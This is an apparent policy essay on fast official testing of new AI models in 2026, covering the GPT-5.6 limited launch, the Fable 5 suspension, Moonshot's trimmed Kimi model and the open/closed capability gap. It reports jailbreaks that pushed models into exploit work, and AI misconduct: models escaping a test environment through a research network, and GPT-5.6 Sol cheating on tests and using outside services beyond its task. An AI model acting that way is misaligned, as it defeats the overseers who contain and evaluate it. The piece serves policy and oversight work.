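The best-documented joint exercises come from the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together public bodies in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Members tested AI systems together in November 2024 and February 2025, then published a third exercise in July 2025. According to the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the UK, Singapore and Japan led the third exercise,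 which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. AISI's list of participants does not include the United States.

These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to measure how quickly members could react. They were still useful preparation, because people who have run the same tests together will find it easier to share the work in an emergency. The American and British institutes had also jointly tested models before their launch, which may be one reason they could publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within a week.

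The network has since agreed on some common methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, avoid benchmarks that are too easy for the best models, and check automatic grading against human judgement. It covers only automated tests, mostly of the kind an evaluator would run on day 1. It leaves out uplift studies and tests of safeguards and of a model's conduct, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of what is special about agentic tests. It also leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice, so a team with a capped connection would have to decide that on the first morning.

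An emergency drill would be easy to design. The organisers could take an open-weight model that evaluators have already studied thoroughly, remove its name and documents, and send it to the teams late on a Friday. They would time how long each team took to get the model running, reach a checked result and agree on a report, then compare the report with the findings of the earlier, slower studies. They could include a deliberate fault, such as a prompt format that lowers the mathematics scores, to see who noticed. The following Wednesday, they could announce a second model and make the teams choose between the two. By the estimate above, a drill for a team of 20 would cost under $200,000.

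## What can be done with a result that arrives within a week?

What anyone can do with a quick result depends largely on who holds the model's weights. In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of two American model families. Those cases, and two decisions companies made themselves, give some idea of how much outside evaluations have mattered in practice.

### What is still possible after a launch

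| Form of release | What the developer can still do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Restrict it to vetted users, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it | Ask or order the developer to act, and warn defenders |
| Open-weight model before the weights are out | The same, and also delay the weights or retrain the model | The same |
| Open-weight model afterwards | Change only its own service and its later models | Repair the systems that attackers might target |

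Some of these actions take hours and others take months. A company can switch off a closed model the day it decides to. Anthropic needed about two weeks to train and test a new filter for Claude Fable 5. Removing an ability by changing the training data probably takes longer, so a finding that arrives four days before the weights are due for release can justify a delay but leaves too little time to produce a safer model.

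Even after the weights are public, companies that host the model can monitor users and block requests. Kimi K3 needs so many chips that many people will use a hosting company instead of running it themselves. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot's licence already places commercial obligations on some of these companies. But a criminal can rent the chips and ignore the licence, so filters at hosting companies would mainly stop casual misuse.

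### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The preview began on 26 June, and the public launch followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

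The request seems to have rested mainly on what OpenAI itself had shown officials about its plans and the models' capabilities. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention any independent test that prompted the request. The company had found that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using a third of the output tokens. Sol also found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but didn't turn them into a complete working attack by itself.

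CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration then gave OpenAI approval. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied this, saying companies need no permission and the testing was voluntary. Without CAISI's results, outsiders can't tell whether the tests affected the launch date.

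Outside testing clearly affected the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organisations began attacking them on 3 June, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before the launch. UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and in each one found universal jailbreaks for hacking, which are techniques that work across many forbidden requests. It often found them within hours, and some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits.

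OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Real attackers would probably take longer than AISI to find them, because AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its rules and the label it gave each attempt. Using the best jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search, the model solved 10% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark before OpenAI added protections, and none afterwards. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed that attack, but weak evidence that the protections would stop a new one.

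The private testing started more than three weeks before the preview, so OpenAI might have made many of these fixes without the government's request. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) said it was unclear whether the company had changed the models themselves.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI called its limit voluntary, whereas Anthropic had no choice. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, it received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

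The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

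Anthropic then ran a comparison that a rapid evaluator could have run. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and its comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. An independent evaluator would also have tried the technique on harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do.

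A prepared team could probably have done both in a few days, but the models were unavailable for almost three weeks. The government could still have acted first and asked for the test right after. A restriction on a closed model is easy to reverse, so imposing one on weak evidence makes sense if somebody has a deadline for checking that evidence.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. CAISI's testing may have helped to end the controls. If CAISI thought as highly of the old safeguards as of the new ones, its findings would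 also have been an argument against imposing the controls.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, Anthropic has since begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
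- how easily others could find it

An evaluator could measure the first two within days by running older models on the same tasks and trying the jailbreak on new tasks. Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon technique would score low on both. The draft doesn't specify what score would justify withdrawing a model, and a government shouldn't let the companies whose models it might withdraw set that threshold.

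### Project Glasswing

Companies can also restrict a model to give defenders a head start. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic based this decision on its own view of the model's hacking ability. AISI's results supported the decision but came too late to have prompted it.

The programme's value depends on who is in it. Large software companies can pass the benefit on to their customers through patches. A hospital with old, specialised equipment gains little if the equipment's maker isn't a partner.

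The June directive also cut Glasswing partners off from Mythos 5, though they could still use Anthropic's older models. The government approved renewed access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from attackers, but it also deprived defenders of it for two weeks or more. Governments could avoid this by deciding before an emergency which defensive users to exempt.

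An open-weight developer can offer a similar head start only until it publishes the weights. Z.ai used its two-week delay with GLM-5.3 partly to provide one, working with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

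### Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce the danger in the model itself. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, the same eleven-day gap as with K3. According to the company's explanation, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed both for the open-weight version and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

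It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to take control of the program within three attempts. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the version meant for release.

The share of failures therefore doubled, but a patient attacker could make up much of the difference with more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the trimmed model would succeed about 42% of the time on a single attempt, and five attempts instead of three would give it a 94% chance of success. Some tasks are probably beyond it however many attempts are made, so the real loss is likely to be larger.

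The trimmed model also appears to be much better at hacking than its predecessor. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's combined hacking index, up from 41% for K3, and 95% on one of the hacking tests, up from 58%. These scores date from before the weights were due, so evaluators should repeat the tests on the downloaded version.

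Maier mentions no outside evaluation that informed the decision. The July finding that K3 attempted attacks without refusing may have encouraged Moonshot, but there is no direct evidence of this. Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier points out that nobody outside the company can check this claim because the comparison used an internal test.

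Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the figures, which suggest that removing training data reduces hacking ability only modestly, because models also learn much of it from general coding practice. Removing data does have an advantage over training a model to refuse. People who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily, but they would have to teach the model missing skills again, though that may not be very hard with public security material.

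### The gap as preparation time

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to a new closed model have some months to fix weaknesses that attackers might later exploit with an open-weight model of similar ability.

Estimates of the lag depend on the test and the models compared:

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Internal tests of open models released from January to September | 6 to 10 months |
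| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on single-skill tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single-skill tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on a simulated network | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, after GLM-5.3 | Combined index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Moonshot, October 2026 | Internal comparison of K3.1 Pro with closed models | at least 3 months |

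Epoch AI's later estimate used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI also warned that its July figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones came about three months after Mythos Preview's first, but Kimi K3's average result was closer to that of February's best closed model.

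A week's delay in testing a new closed model uses up only 3 to 6% of the four to seven months of preparation time, while a month's delay would use up about 14 to 25%.

A week can matter more when an open-weight model is about to be released. The institutes published their assessment of K3 four days before the weights were due, so a week's delay would have left no notice. But defenders can't do much in a week. In the Verizon figures, organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. If they fixed the same share of the remaining flaws each day, they would fix about 1 − 0.5^(7/43), or 11%, in a week and 6% in four days. These estimates are probably optimistic, because most organisations in those figures never completed their fixes.

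The extra week helps most with decisions that can be carried out quickly. A developer can postpone a release with one announcement, and a bank can move its most exposed systems to the front of its patching queue. Replacing old equipment can take years, so for that defenders should rely on the forecast from closed models instead of waiting for a particular open model.

A quick test can also check that forecast. K3 was roughly as far behind the best closed models as AISI's estimate of the gap implied, so defenders who had planned on a lag of several months had little reason to change their plans. If K3 had matched those models, the plans would have been months out of date, and a test in the first week would have been the earliest independent warning.

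### Is testing at release too late?

Apollo Research and others object that testing at release can come too late, as it would have for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. Chatham House emphasised that all this happened inside a private research environment, before any period for outside testing.

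The objection doesn't depend on this incident. Some people accused OpenAI of exaggerating it to advertise how powerful its models were, and Chatham House noted that both companies had given few details beyond their first posts. But developers use new models for their own research long before customers see them, and thieves could steal the weights during that time. Delaying a launch for more testing doesn't reduce either risk, and it may lengthen the period in which only the company uses the model.

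AISI has suggested testing models at intervals throughout their lifecycle, for example whenever a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks. Apollo Research wants outsiders to review the training runs. The reviewer would see the company's sensitive records but publish only a conclusion. By working with several developers, the reviewer could also build expertise on deceptive models. Apollo concedes that this works only if such reviews become normal practice instead of an arrangement with one willing company.

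That condition is the main limit on the objection. If a developer doesn't admit evaluators, outsiders can't review its training runs and can test its models only after public release. Governments therefore need evaluators inside the companies that allow them, and a team that can quickly test models from the companies that don't.

Tests near release can also reveal risks of internal use. In AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples. When one task was impossible, it ran code on an outside service using credentials that weren't sensitive, which set off a security alert at AISI. OpenAI published these findings on 9 July, about two weeks before Chatham House wrote about the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody could have predicted the break-in from them, but they were a reason to watch such models more closely inside the company. Findings like these can still be used in training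 the next model, even if they come too late for the current one.

### Rivalry and false reassurance

People can also treat a fast official result as a measure of which country is ahead. Chatham House criticised the debate about K3 for focusing on whether America or China was ahead rather than on what the models could do. It pointed out that the models in the Hugging Face incident belonged to an American company and ran on American chips, so a ban on Chinese models would not have prevented it. Such a ban would also hurt British start-ups that rely on cheap open models.

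The American record partly supports this worry. CAISI published its findings on K3, but the administration never published the evidence for its request about GPT-5.6, and it was Anthropic that told the public about CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards. A reader of the official reports would learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones.

Evaluators still need to compare models from different countries to estimate the gap between them. They could make these comparisons less political by applying the same publication rules to all developers and starting with what a new model lets attackers do. Joint UK-US work helps less than it might, because both governments have reasons to want the American companies ahead. A second test by an institute in a country with no leading developer would be more convincing.

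A favorable result from an official body can also mislead, especially when people mistake a test for an approval. In July a White House official insisted that the government doesn't approve releases. But a week earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the commerce secretary had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A customer who read only the commerce secretary's statement could reasonably conclude that the government had certified the model as safe.

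The two institutes' comments on safeguards show how much the details of a test matter. The phrase "extraordinarily strong", which Anthropic attributes to CAISI, leaves out who attacked the safeguards, for how long and with what access. AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 were less comforting but more useful, because they covered what AISI could see, roughly how long the attacks took and what it expected to happen next. The worst case would be a private clearance that a company could advertise while the limits of the test stayed secret. An institute could prevent this by agreeing to test a model only if it may publish a short statement of what it tested and what it left out.
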